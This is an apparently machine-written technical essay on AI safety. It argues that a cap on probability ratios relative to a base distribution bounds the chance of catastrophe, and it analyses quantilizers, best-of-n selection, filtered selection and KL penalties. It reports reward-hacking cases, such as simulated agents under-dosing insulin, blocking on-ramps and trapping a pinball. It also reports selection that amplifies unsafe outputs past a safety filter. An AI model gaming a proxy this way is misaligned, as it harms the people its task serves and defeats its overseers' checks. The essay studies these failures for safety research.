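# Limiting the probability of catastrophe instead of expected loss when an AI system is held close to a base distribution

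## What the reply claims and the arithmetic behind it

The designers of an AI system can rarely write down everything they want from it, so they have it optimize a proxy, a score that only approximates what they want. Optimizing a proxy hard tends to produce behaviour that scores well but helps nobody. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers and the proxy is average vehicle speed. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, which raised the average by letting traffic already on the highway move faster but left the drivers on the ramps stuck.

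A common proposal for preventing this lets the system optimize only while its behaviour stays close to a base distribution, which is a set of probabilities over actions, outputs or whole courses of behaviour. The designers believe this distribution is safe, for example because people already act that way or because an earlier system did so without trouble. When actions follow one another in time, the base distribution is usually called the base policy. Optimizing under this restriction produces the constrained policy. Developers of chatbots use one version of the idea when they penalize KL divergence, an average measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. Another version is the quantilizer, which draws at random from the best-scoring fraction of the base distribution.

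### The objection

Critics answer that a small change in behaviour can have very different consequences. A surgeon who follows the textbook except for one cut a centimetre too far to the left can still kill the patient. If one changed action can do unlimited damage, then keeping a system's actions close to the base distribution does not limit its expected loss, which is the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability.

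In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments, a controller decides how much insulin to give simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true goal is the patient's health, while the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin. A controller that tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy stays close to it on each dose, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. On the health score, where less negative is better, the base policy got −72.6 thousand and unrestricted optimization of the proxy got −599 thousand. Penalizing the distance between action probabilities brought the score back to between −73 and −75 thousand at the best settings they found, which is no better than the base policy. They also prove that almost no measure of closeness between action probabilities can guarantee a minimum result on the true goal.

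Their own remedy compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there, and in the insulin simulator it raised the score to −47.6 thousand. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The remedy's guarantee is measured in standard deviations of the true reward under the base policy, and that standard deviation can be infinite when rare harms have no limit on their size. The method also fails in some simpler worlds. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a test, in four small grid worlds, of whether any penalty weight ranks a policy trained on the true reward above both the untouched safe policy and the policy that exploits the proxy. For policies that mostly take their best-looking action and occasionally a random one, such a weight existed in 60, 40, 30 and 0 percent of training runs,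 depending on the world. For a softer kind of policy, it existed in every run in one world and in none in the other three.

Carey (2019) proves the simplest form of the objection in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Suppose the proxy omits consequences that may be arbitrarily good or bad, and we know only that their expected loss under the base distribution is at most some fixed amount. Then any policy except an exact copy of the base distribution can have an arbitrarily large expected loss.

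Suppose the base distribution chooses between two actions with equal probability. One does harm of size M and the other does good of size M, so the base has an expected loss of zero. A constrained policy that chooses the harmful action 51 percent of the time is still very close to the base, but its expected loss is 0.02 × M, which can be arbitrarily large because M has no assumed limit.

### The reply

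In that example, the probability of the harmful action rose from 50 percent to 51 percent, whether M stands for a broken window or the end of civilization. The reply to the critics starts from this fact. It concedes that closeness to the base distribution does not limit expected loss, but claims that some kinds of closeness limit how much more likely the worst outcome becomes than it was under the base distribution.

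The people responsible fix in advance a set of outcomes they consider unacceptable. Any outcome in the set counts as a catastrophe, regardless of its severity. The base rate, p, is the probability of catastrophe in one use of the system when behaviour comes from the unchanged base distribution. The ratio cap, C, is the largest factor by which the constrained policy may multiply the base probability of any single action. With C = 100, if the base takes an action once in a million uses, the constrained policy may take it at most once in ten thousand.

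The derivation has three steps.

1. Write B(a) for the base probability of an action a, and π(a) for its probability under the constrained policy. The ratio cap means that π(a) ≤ C × B(a) for every action.
2. Take any set of actions and add up both sides of that inequality over the set. The left side becomes the probability that the constrained policy acts within the set, and the right side becomes C times the probability that the base does. So no set of actions is more than C times as likely as before, and nobody needs to know which actions are in it.
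3. An action seldom settles the outcome by itself, so let w(a) be the probability that the world turns action a into a catastrophe. The base rate p is the sum of B(a) × w(a) over all actions. Under the constrained policy the probability is the sum of π(a) × w(a), which by the first step is at most C times the same sum. Hence the probability of catastrophe is at most C × p.

Suppose people doing some job take a risky action once in ten million uses, and the action ends in catastrophe one time in a hundred. Then p is one in a billion. Under a cap of 100, the risky action happens at most once in 100,000 uses, and the catastrophe at most once in ten million.

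The second step is a lemma that Vyas, Kakade and Barak proved for copyright protection in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). Their base is a "safe" model that never had access to a given copyrighted work, and their catastrophe is an output substantially similar to that work. They measure the cap in bits, where k bits correspond to C = 2^k, so a cap of 100 is about 6.6 bits. The third step follows from the data processing inequality, which says that two distributions passed through the same random process cannot end up further apart than they started. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves this for a family of distance measures, and the logarithm of the ratio cap is the extreme member of that family.

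The reply is strong because its derivation doesn't depend on the size of the harm, the quality of the proxy, or the intelligence of the system that optimizes that proxy. It also doesn't require anyone to recognize a dangerous action on sight. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare the base to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who couldn't vouch for any particular apple can still pick one at random and very likely get a good one.

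The drawback is that the worst case, C × p, can occur. If the proxy gives its highest scores to catastrophic actions, the optimizer will raise their probability as far as the constraint allows.

The cap must also be finite, and many ways of keeping a policy close to the base don't make it finite. If the constrained policy ever takes an action that the base never takes, the ratio for that action is infinite. Carey points out that this affects a large class of methods. When a system chooses from a continuous range, such as steering angles, the base gives any one exact value a probability of zero. A system that picks the single best value therefore has no finite cap, however heavily its objective rewards imitation.

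The cap has to cover everything the system does in one use. If a controller may raise the probability of each dose by up to a factor of 1.01, those factors multiply over a thousand doses, and a whole course of treatment may become 21,000 times as likely as under the base. This is how the insulin controller could stay close to the base in each action and still harm the patient. For this reason, *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for holding a language model near one trained only on permissively licensed text, sets its budget over the entire output instead of word by word. Its usual measure, however, is KL divergence, which is an average and not a cap.

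### Expected harm and the probability of harm

A ratio cap does limit expected harm relative to the base. *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (2022) shows that, over all quantities that are never negative, the largest possible ratio of the average under the constrained policy to the average under the base is exactly C. If the quantity is 1 when a catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise, this gives the limit on probability derived above. If the quantity is the size of the harm, it follows that expected harm is at most C times the base's expected harm.

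This second result is the older one in AI safety. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, gives two examples. A system that picks from the top 10 percent of the base's actions has an expected loss at most 10 times the base's, and one that picks from the top 1 percent has an expected loss at most 100 times the base's.

The reply's claim answers the critics directly, but only for moderate harms. It applies only to quantities that are never negative, so it doesn't contradict the coin example. In that example, large benefits under the base cancelled large harms, and the net figure hid both. If only the harms are counted, the expected harm is M/2 under the base and 0.51 × M under the constrained policy, an increase of 2 percent.

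The bound on expected harm doesn't help when the base's own expected harm is infinite, or finite but impossible to estimate. Suppose that under the base, harm of size 2 has probability 1/2, harm of size 4 has probability 1/4, harm of size 8 has probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected harm, so the total is infinite, and multiplying it by C gives no limit. But the probability of harm above 1,000 is 1 in 512, and a constrained policy with a cap of 2 can raise it to at most 1 in 256.

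If one person values the loss of all future generations at 10^20 and another at 10^30, their figures for expected harm differ by a factor of ten billion even when they agree on every probability. The limit on the probability of catastrophe is the same for both.

A defender of the reply can add that if the base is what people already do, and its expected harm is infinite, then the present state of affairs is also infinitely bad by the standard of expected loss. That standard then cannot distinguish the constrained policy from ordinary life, so it cannot be what makes the constrained policy unacceptable. A critic can respond that more frequent disasters are still worse, even if expected harm is infinite in both cases. That seems right, but the objection is then that C × p is too large, which the reply can address quantitatively.

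The reply's limit does not distinguish between more and less severe catastrophes. A set that includes both a regional blackout and human extinction has a single base rate, and nearly all of it might come from blackouts. But the derivation works for every set, so anyone who cares more about extinction can define a smaller set with its own, much lower base rate and apply the same C. Whether people should be content with a limit on probability is a separate question.

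### When the same action has different effects

The third step of the derivation used the same w(a) for both policies, which assumes that an action is equally likely to lead to catastrophe whoever, or whatever, takes it. This is plausible for a program that answers a single question, but it can fail badly for a machine that takes over work from people, and the failure would not show up in the mathematics.

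Speed is one reason. A clerk who sends a wrong payment instruction usually has a few minutes before sending the next one, and a colleague may catch the mistake. A machine may be just as likely as the clerk to send that instruction, but it may send ten thousand more before anyone opens the first.

Copies are a worse problem. Suppose that a thousand traders each decide, independently, to sell everything on 1 percent of mornings. The chance that they all sell on the same morning is 1 in 10^2000. If a thousand copies of one model replace them, each copy also sells on 1 percent of mornings, so it matches its trader exactly, with a ratio cap of 1. But the copies all read the same news and reach the same decision, so all thousand sell together on 1 percent of mornings. Demski and Garrabrant make the more general point that an agent smaller than its world may have copies of itself elsewhere in that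 world, which makes it unclear where its own output ends and its surroundings begin.

People also react to a policy as a whole, not just to the actions it produces. Once people learn that a system approves one fraudulent claim in a million, someone will submit millions of them. Supervisors who have watched a system work well for a year stop checking it, so they miss errors they would have caught from a new employee.

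Redefining the action fixes part of this problem. If an "action" includes its timing and everything all the copies do that day, then the world responds to the action alone and the derivation holds again. But the base distribution must then supply probabilities for such days, and a record of people working separately at human speed contains no such days. The redefinition therefore mostly moves the difficulty into the ratio cap, which becomes enormous or unknown, though that is still better than leaving the difficulty hidden.

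### The test

Whether the reply succeeds in a given case comes down to three requirements:

- The way of measuring closeness has to imply a finite ratio cap C on everything the system does in one use.
- Somebody needs good grounds for an upper limit on the base rate p, in the situations that the system will actually meet.
- C × p × n has to stay below the tolerated probability, where n is the number of uses and the tolerated probability is the highest chance of catastrophe that those responsible will accept over all of those uses.

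Multiplying by n doesn't require the uses to be independent, because the chance that at least one of n uses ends in catastrophe is never greater than the sum of their separate chances.

With a base rate of one in a billion and a cap of 100, each use has a probability of catastrophe of at most one in ten million. Over a million uses, the total probability can reach about 10 percent, which hardly anybody would accept for a real catastrophe. (The exact figure is 9.5 percent if the uses are independent and each is as bad as the cap allows.) Over the same million uses, the base distribution alone would have a total probability of 0.1 percent.

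| Base rate p | Ratio cap C | Uses n | Upper limit on the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 (the base unchanged) | 1 million | 0.1 percent |
| 1 in a billion | 10 | 1 million | 1 percent |
| 1 in a billion | 100 | 1 million | 10 percent |
| 1 in a billion | 100 | 1 billion | none, since the product exceeds 1 |
| 1 in a trillion | 100 | 1 million | 0.01 percent |

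The product also limits how much optimization a given base can support. With p at one in a billion, a million uses and a tolerated probability of 1 percent, C can be at most 10. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same choice for quantilizers and are uneasy about it. Raising the cap improves performance but also increases the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Its everyday results may not show where that point is.

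The base rate p depends on the input, though the formula makes it look fixed. Vyas and colleagues discuss a user who types "print the following text" and then pastes in a copyrighted work. Even a model that never had access to the work will reproduce it with high probability. Their definition still holds, because the constrained model is hardly more likely to reproduce the work than the safe one, but p has risen from almost zero to almost one. They find this reasonable for copyright, since the user is responsible for the copying. It would be little reassurance if the result were a catastrophe. An estimate of p therefore has to cover the inputs the system will actually receive, including those designed to cause harm.

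The product C × p × n covers only catastrophes that a single use causes, but harm can also build up across individually harmless uses. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that this can happen under the copyright definition. A model can respect the cap on every output and still leak a few bits of its training data with each answer, so a user who sends a fixed series of prompts can reconstruct a protected text word for word. Preventing this kind of harm requires a cap on the whole series, and caps multiply, so a factor of 2 per use becomes about 10^30 over a hundred uses.

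### What clean trials can establish

The obvious way to set an upper limit on p is to run the base many times, or look up how often people have done the same thing, and count the catastrophes. The count will usually be zero for any event serious enough to be called a catastrophe, and medical researchers have long asked what can be inferred from a count of zero.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for fellow surgeons who were reporting new operations without a single death. If an event has not occurred in N trials, and N is above 30, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/N. A surgeon with a hundred operations and no deaths can therefore rule out a death rate above about 3 percent at that confidence level, but cannot rule out lower rates.

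To derive the formula, suppose the event has true probability p. Then N independent trials all pass without it with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−Np) for small p. This falls to 5 percent when Np is about 3, so if the true rate were above 3/N, N trials would all pass without the event less than one time in twenty. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent only raises the 3 to about 7.

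A system with a ratio cap of 100, ten thousand uses and a tolerated probability of 1 percent needs a base rate no higher than 1e-8, or one in a hundred million. Showing this at 95 percent confidence takes about 300 million trials without a catastrophe. Run one after another at one minute each, they would take about 570 years.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use, and both conditions fail easily. A million runs on the same ten inputs are much closer to ten trials than to a million. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups of patients. Similarly, if only a thousand of the 300 million trials involved some unusual situation, the limit for that situation rises to 3 in 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, also raises the question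 of how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, which people forget to ask when no harm was recorded. A trial can be counted as free of failure only if somebody would have noticed one.

3/N is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. Someone who has good theoretical reasons to think a catastrophe is impossible under the base can rely on those reasons, but the record alone supports only the upper bound.

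Replacing p with 3/N in the test removes the base rate from the rule. The number of clean trials must then be at least the number of planned uses times 3 × C, divided by the tolerated probability. With a cap C of 100 and a tolerated probability of 1 percent, that is 30,000 clean trials of the base for every use of the system. Testing the constrained policy directly would remove C from the calculation and reduce the requirement to 300 trials per use. But much of the base's record may already exist, from years in which people or an older system did the same work.

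## Quantilizers and best-of-n selection

A designer can choose a finite ratio cap in advance and build the selection rule around it. Jessica Taylor did this with the quantilizer, which she described in forum posts of September 2015 and January 2016 and in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI and ethics. LessWrong's short entry *Quantilization* treats it as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. But best-of-n selection, a closely related method, is now widely used with language models.

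A quantilizer has one setting, the fraction q, and works as follows.

1. Rank all the actions that the base distribution might take, from the highest proxy score to the lowest.
2. Go down the ranking and add up the base probabilities until they reach q. If the last action would overshoot, count only as much of its probability as fits.
3. Draw one action from this top portion, giving each action a chance equal to its counted base probability divided by q.

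Suppose the base takes the best-scoring action 5 percent of the time, the next best 10 percent and a poor one 85 percent. With q = 0.1, the top portion holds all of the best action's 5 percent and half of the next one's 10 percent. The quantilizer therefore takes each of these two half the time and never takes the poor one. The best action is now ten times as likely as under the base. No action's probability can rise by a larger factor, because step 3 divides by q, which makes the ratio cap 1/q. With q = 1 the quantilizer copies the base, and as q approaches zero it comes to take only the best-scoring action that the base ever takes.

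The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, presented quantilization as an improvement on satisficing, in which a system accepts any action that is good enough. One objection to satisficing is that building a ruthless maximizer to do the job may well be good enough. A quantilizer can do this at most 1/q times as often as its base distribution of human actions, and people hardly ever do it. Likewise, if people almost never reduce cancer rates by spreading another fatal disease, a quantilizer will seldom do so either, even if its proxy measures only cancer rates.

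### The highest score a cap allows

Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same ratio cap has a higher average proxy score. The cap limits each action's probability to at most C times its base probability. To maximize the average score, a policy should give the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then do the same for the next highest, until the probabilities sum to 1. At that point the chosen actions have a combined base probability of 1/C, so the policy is the quantilizer with q = 1/C. Any other policy gives some probability to a lower-ranked action while a higher-ranked one is still below its cap, and moving probability from the first to the second never lowers the average score.

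Once the designer has set the cap, no selection rule that stays within it can achieve a higher expected proxy score than the quantilizer. However, the theorem applies only to the proxy score. The quantilizer gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows, regardless of their actual effects.

With q = 0.01 and a base rate of one in a million, the probability of catastrophe is at most one in ten thousand per use. Over a hundred uses it can reach 1 percent.

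This worst case can occur with an ordinary proxy. Suppose technicians at a chemical plant skip a pressure check in one job out of a hundred. Skipping it causes an explosion one time in ten thousand, and jobs with the check never cause one, so the base rate is one in a million. If the proxy is speed and the check takes up most of the time, the jobs without it are the fastest 1 percent. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 will then skip the check every time, and one job in ten thousand will end in an explosion. This happens even though the proxy doesn't reward explosions, because every job that can cause one is in the top 1 percent.

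The quantilizer's probability of catastrophe is s × p / q, where p is the base's probability of catastrophe and s is the share of the base's catastrophes that come from the top-scoring fraction q. If s is 1, the risk reaches its limit of p / q. If scores are unrelated to catastrophe, s equals q and the risk stays at p. If catastrophes never score in the top fraction, s is zero and so is the risk, which makes the quantilizer safer than the people it imitates.

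A cautious designer has to assume that s is 1, because a base that is safe enough to use has too few catastrophes on record to estimate s from their proxy scores. The designer should also keep q far above the base rate p. If q is as small as p, the top portion may contain nothing but catastrophes, and the cap allows a catastrophe with probability 1.

### Carey's analysis of hidden value

Carey asked what a quantilizer can guarantee about overall performance. In his model, true performance is the proxy score plus a hidden value, positive or negative, that covers everything the designer left out of the proxy. The hidden value is known only to average at least −k under the base distribution. His answer depends on whether the hidden value has an upper limit, a lower limit or neither.

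In Taylor's original setting, hidden value can be very bad but never good, and the ratio cap limits the average hidden loss to k/q. With k = 1, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.05 raises this limit from 10 to 20, so the guarantee improves only if the average proxy score rises by more than 10.

Carey extended the result to hidden values with any upper limit c. The guaranteed limit on hidden loss then grows to (k + (1 − q) × c)/q. With k = 1, q = 0.1 and c = 5, it is 55 instead of 10. The limit grows because unplanned benefits are now possible, and they can offset harms in the base's average. The base might gain a hidden 5 from nine actions in ten and lose a hidden 55 on the tenth, for an average loss of 1. If the tenth has the best proxy score, the quantilizer always chooses it and loses 55. Even so, no other policy with the same cap has a better guarantee.

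Carey's theorem allows single actions to have hidden costs of any size, provided that the average hidden cost under the base distribution is limited. The guarantee fails if hidden benefits are unlimited. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building quantilizers from language models, got this condition backwards, writing that the guarantee disappears if hidden costs have no upper limit.

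Suppose instead that hidden losses have a limit, c, and hidden benefits don't. Quantilizing is then never the best choice. Always taking the best-scoring action guarantees its proxy score minus c, and copying the base guarantees the base's average proxy score minus k. For any other policy, Carey constructs a hidden value under which it performs no better than a weighted average of those two guarantees, and so no better than the larger one. For example, let the base average 10 on the proxy with k = 5, and let the best action score 50. If hidden losses can't exceed 20, optimizing guarantees 30 and imitating guarantees 5, so the designer should optimize. If hidden losses can reach 1,000, optimizing guarantees −950, so the designer should imitate.

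When hidden value is unbounded above and below, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee on expected value. The earlier example of two actions, one doing harm of size M and the other an equal amount of good, illustrates this result.

Suppose the base distribution takes each of these actions once in a million uses, and only the harmful one scores well. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then takes the harmful action once in ten thousand uses and never takes the beneficial one. Its expected hidden loss is M/10,000, which grows without limit as M increases, but the probability of the harmful action stays at one in ten thousand.

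Here the limit on the probability of catastrophe gives protection that the expected-value guarantee cannot, because a benefit elsewhere can't offset the probability of a catastrophe. Carey's theorem is correct, but the limit of p/q still holds.

The limit needs its own assumption about p, because Carey's k doesn't constrain p. A base distribution that causes disasters half the time satisfies his condition if it does equally great good the rest of the time. The limit also doesn't protect against losing the base distribution's benefits. For example, nurses who chat with patients may notice symptoms that no proxy measures, and a quantilizer that scores visits by their length may drop the chatting. If this leads to catastrophes, the limit still applies, since the base rate already includes visits without a chat. If it only makes the care worse, the derivation doesn't rule it out.

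### The early experiments

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) tested quantilization in a small grid world. One square displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, while the goal squares were worth 0.9. A standard learning algorithm got a high displayed reward but a low true reward. The quantilizing agent got a similar displayed reward and a much higher true reward, although its results varied much more.

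Carey followed with three games in which people had supplied the base distribution by playing.

- *Mountain Car* has a car in a valley between two hills. The true goal is to reach the finish quickly, but the proxy rewards the car for being far to the right. Carey played 901 rounds himself.
- *Hopper* is a simulated hopping robot. The true goal is to stay up and travel forward, and the proxy is how far the robot leans forward at the ankle. The base came from 3,835 demonstrations, played by Carey and a student volunteer.
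- *Video Pinball* uses the game's own score as the proxy. The true score subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce forever. Carey took 380 demonstrations from a public collection.

The systems that optimized the proxy exploited it in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers got better true scores than the optimizers in every game, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the players only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

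This isn't what the theory predicts, because Pinball is the only one of the three where hidden value has an upper limit, and so the only one where the quantilizer has a guarantee. One likely reason is the small amount of data, since the top 1 percent of 380 demonstrations is about four games, compared with 38 in Hopper. Carey also points out that a network trained on sampled demonstrations only approximates the true quantilizer, so the cap of 1/q wasn't strictly enforced. The experiments are good evidence that staying near human play prevents crude exploitation of a proxy, but they measured average scores and used far too few games to test a limit on rare events.

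### Keeping the best of n drafts

Best-of-n selection draws n outputs independently from the base, scores each with the proxy and returns the highest-scoring one. With language models, the base is usually the unmodified model, and the proxy is a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The method is far easier to run than an exact quantilizer because it doesn't require knowing any probabilities or ranking all possible outputs.

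Best-of-n selection can return only a draft it has sampled, so its output can be catastrophic only if at least one of the n drafts is. If each draft has probability p of being catastrophic, all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of catastrophe is therefore at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is never more than n × p. When p is one in a million, this limit is about one in ten thousand for best-of-100, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. With a million drafts, it is 63 percent.

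The argument still holds when an output leads to catastrophe only some of the time, because we can treat the chance outcome of each draft as if it were settled in advance. But it requires the rejected drafts to be harmless. If an agent tries a hundred plans in the real world and then keeps the best one, any of the hundred could cause a catastrophe.

The ratio can be calculated exactly for each output. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the probability of returning an output as F^n − G^n, where F is the chance that one base draw scores no higher than that output and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. For the best-scoring output, F is 1 and G is 1 minus its base probability, so the formula matches the limit above. The worst case is again that catastrophes outscore everything else. *BOND* (2024), a paper on training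 a model to imitate best-of-n, derives a version that allows for ties. This version multiplies the base probability by a sum of n terms, none larger than 1, and by another factor of at most 1, so the ratio is at most n. A model trained to imitate best-of-n has this cap only to the extent that the imitation is exact.

Taylor's theorem on quantilizers implies that best-of-n scores lower on the proxy than its cap allows. The gap appears in the win rate, which is how often the selected output scores higher on the proxy than a fresh draw from the base. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n has a win rate of at most n/(n + 1). A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap, and when no outputs tie its win rate is 1 − q/2, or 1 − 1/(2n), which is higher for any n above 1.

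| Ratio cap | Win rate, best-of-n | Win rate, quantilizer | Highest probability of catastrophe at a base rate of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9 percent | 95 percent | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 99.0 percent | 99.5 percent | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 percent | 99.95 percent | about 1 in 1,000 |

At equal caps, the quantilizer fails to win about half as often as best-of-n. The table also suggests stopping early, because going from 10 drafts to 100 adds about eight percentage points to the win rate and going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than one, while each step multiplies the possible risk by ten. This advice doesn't help with tasks where the base rarely succeeds, because an output that beats 99 percent of the drafts may still be a failure.

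In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) looked for a version of best-of-n that doesn't get worse as the number of drafts grows, and the solution to their optimization problem is a quantilizer. In practice, the system generates N drafts and returns one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With 10,000 drafts and M = 100, it picks at random among the best 100.

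Each draft then has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being returned, however high its score. With 10,000 drafts, the probability of catastrophe is at most 10,000 × p/100, or 100 × p, compared with a cap of 10,000 × p for ordinary best-of-10,000. In Sriraman and Block's method, extra drafts bring the system closer to an exact quantilizer without raising the cap. But they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain more common, because both methods perform about equally well when properly tuned.

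*Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether this approach is worthwhile. The proxy score improves only as the cap loosens, and doubling the cap takes twice as many drafts, so using a larger model may be a more efficient way to get better answers. These objections about performance are fair, but a more serious one concerns the base distribution. The post considers prompting a language model to write as a good and extremely capable person. Some of the drafts may instead imitate someone who wrongly believes he is good, or a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. Asking for more ability in the prompt also changes the base distribution, and therefore how often such drafts appear. If one draft in a thousand is of this kind, best-of-1,000 may return one more often than not, even though its cap is exactly what the designer intended.

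### Selection behind a safety filter

Developers often use a safety model to reject outputs it classifies as unsafe, then return the output that the reward model scores highest among the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) separates two sources of risk when the filter makes mistakes. Contamination is the share of accepted outputs that are unsafe. Amplification is the further increase in risk from choosing among them by score.

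Their main theorem bounds the risk of an unsafe output by comparing how likely high-scoring safe and unsafe drafts are. For any score t, let a be the probability that a single draft is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let b be the same probability for an unsafe draft. If the N drafts include at least one of these unsafe drafts and none of the safe ones, the system must return an unsafe output. This happens with probability (1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N, so the risk is at least that high. A matching argument, in which a safe draft outscores every unsafe one, gives an upper limit.

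Suppose no safe draft can score above t, but 1 percent of all drafts are unsafe, pass the filter and score above t. The system then returns an unsafe output at least 63 percent of the time with 100 drafts and at least 99 percent of the time with 500. More generally, the probability of an unsafe output approaches 1 as N grows whenever very high scores are sufficiently more common among the unsafe accepted drafts than among the safe ones. A filter with a tiny average error doesn't prevent this. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with only two possible outputs, one of them unsafe with base probability ε, in which the risk is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the maximum possible under best-of-n selection. If ε is one in a thousand, about 3,000 drafts give a 95 percent chance of an unsafe output.

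They also ran a simulation in which 39 percent of drafts were safe and accepted, 1 percent were unsafe and accepted, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60 percent. The reward model's errors were five times as widely spread on the unsafe accepted drafts as on the safe ones. The share of returned outputs that were unsafe rose from 2.3 percent with one draft to 99.96 percent with 8,192. Picking at random among the accepted drafts kept the risk near its starting level. When the errors were equally spread on safe and unsafe drafts, the risk fell to zero by 32 drafts, so a large number of drafts isn't dangerous by itself.

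The effect was much milder in a real language model. Wachi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 714 test prompts from collections of harmful requests and drew 256 answers to each. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, the Beaver reward model ranked them, and a separate classifier judged which were unsafe. When at least one answer passed the filter, the returned answer was unsafe 9.1 percent of the time with one answer drawn and 13.4 percent with 256. With 256, every accepted answer was unsafe in only 1.6 percent of cases; in the other 11.7 percent, a safe answer had also been accepted but an unsafe one scored higher.

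They then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, keeping the same answers and filter. The unsafe share at 256 drafts fell to 6.8 percent, lower than with a single draft. Beaver tended to give its highest scores to unsafe answers, whereas Skywork tended to give them to safe ones, so in the quantilizer's terms s was high for Beaver and low for Skywork.

The general limit of n × p would have been useless here, because at a contamination of 9.1 percent it exceeds 1 once there are eleven drafts. The actual risk rose by only about half with Beaver and fell with Skywork. These results are reassuring about these reward models on these prompts, but they give no reason to expect the same of another reward model.

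A cap on the ratio of a system's output probabilities to those of its base distribution limits how much selection can amplify the risk of an unsafe output, but it doesn't remove the risk already in the base. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is unsafe, and a filter catches 99 percent of the unsafe drafts while passing nearly all the safe ones. About one accepted draft in 100,000 is then unsafe. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses among the accepted drafts can multiply this risk by up to 100, back to one in 1,000, which cancels the filter's benefit. A cap of 10 would limit the risk to one in 10,000. Even with no selection, the risk stays at one in 100,000, and lowering it further requires a better filter or a better base distribution.

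The caps of n and 1/q also depend on every draft coming from the base distribution itself. Wachi and colleagues exclude tree search and other methods that use scores to steer drafts as the model writes them. A system that keeps the best of ten candidates for each sentence can multiply the probability of a twenty-sentence answer by up to 10^20.

They limit amplification by bounding a different measure of closeness, the coverage coefficient, which is the average under the final policy of the ratio of an output's final probability to its filtered probability. They prove that the risk can exceed the contamination by at most the square root of (K − 1) × κ × (1 − κ), where K is the coverage coefficient and κ is the contamination. This bound is much weaker than a ratio cap for rare events. With K = 100 and a contamination of one in a million, the risk may still reach 1 percent, because a policy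 can make a very rare output 10,000 times as likely without raising the average above 100. A ratio cap of 100 would limit the risk to one in ten thousand.

The specific method they propose happens to satisfy both. It cuts off extreme reward scores and then favours high-scoring drafts only moderately, and a step in their proof shows that no accepted output's probability rises by more than a fixed factor. In the simulation that factor was 5, which limits the risk to 12.5 percent when contamination is 2.5 percent, while the bound from their coverage theorem is about 34 percent. The measured risk stayed between 1.5 and 2.4 percent however many drafts they drew. With Skywork, however, the method returned unsafe answers 8.7 percent of the time, against 6.8 percent for plain best-of-256. When the proxy ranks safe outputs highest, a tighter cap reduces safety as well as score.

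## Language models trained under a KL penalty

Quantilizers and best-of-n selection choose among a language model's outputs without changing the model. Developers more often change the model by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model trained on people's preferences. To keep the trained model close to the original, developers lower the score by a penalty for the KL divergence between the two. Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay small even when a rare event becomes common.

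### How the penalty works

KL divergence compares two distributions output by output. For each output, take the ratio of its new probability to its base probability, and then the natural logarithm of that ratio. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over outputs drawn from the new distribution:

KL(π‖B) = the sum over all outputs x of π(x) × ln(π(x)/B(x))

The KL divergence of the trained model from the base is zero when their distributions are identical and infinite if the trained model can produce something the base cannot. If the base gives two answers equally often and the trained model gives the first one 90 percent of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

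The model is then trained to maximize its average score minus λ times its KL divergence from the base model. The penalty weight λ, which many papers write as β, determines how much a given departure from the base model must raise the average score to offset the penalty.

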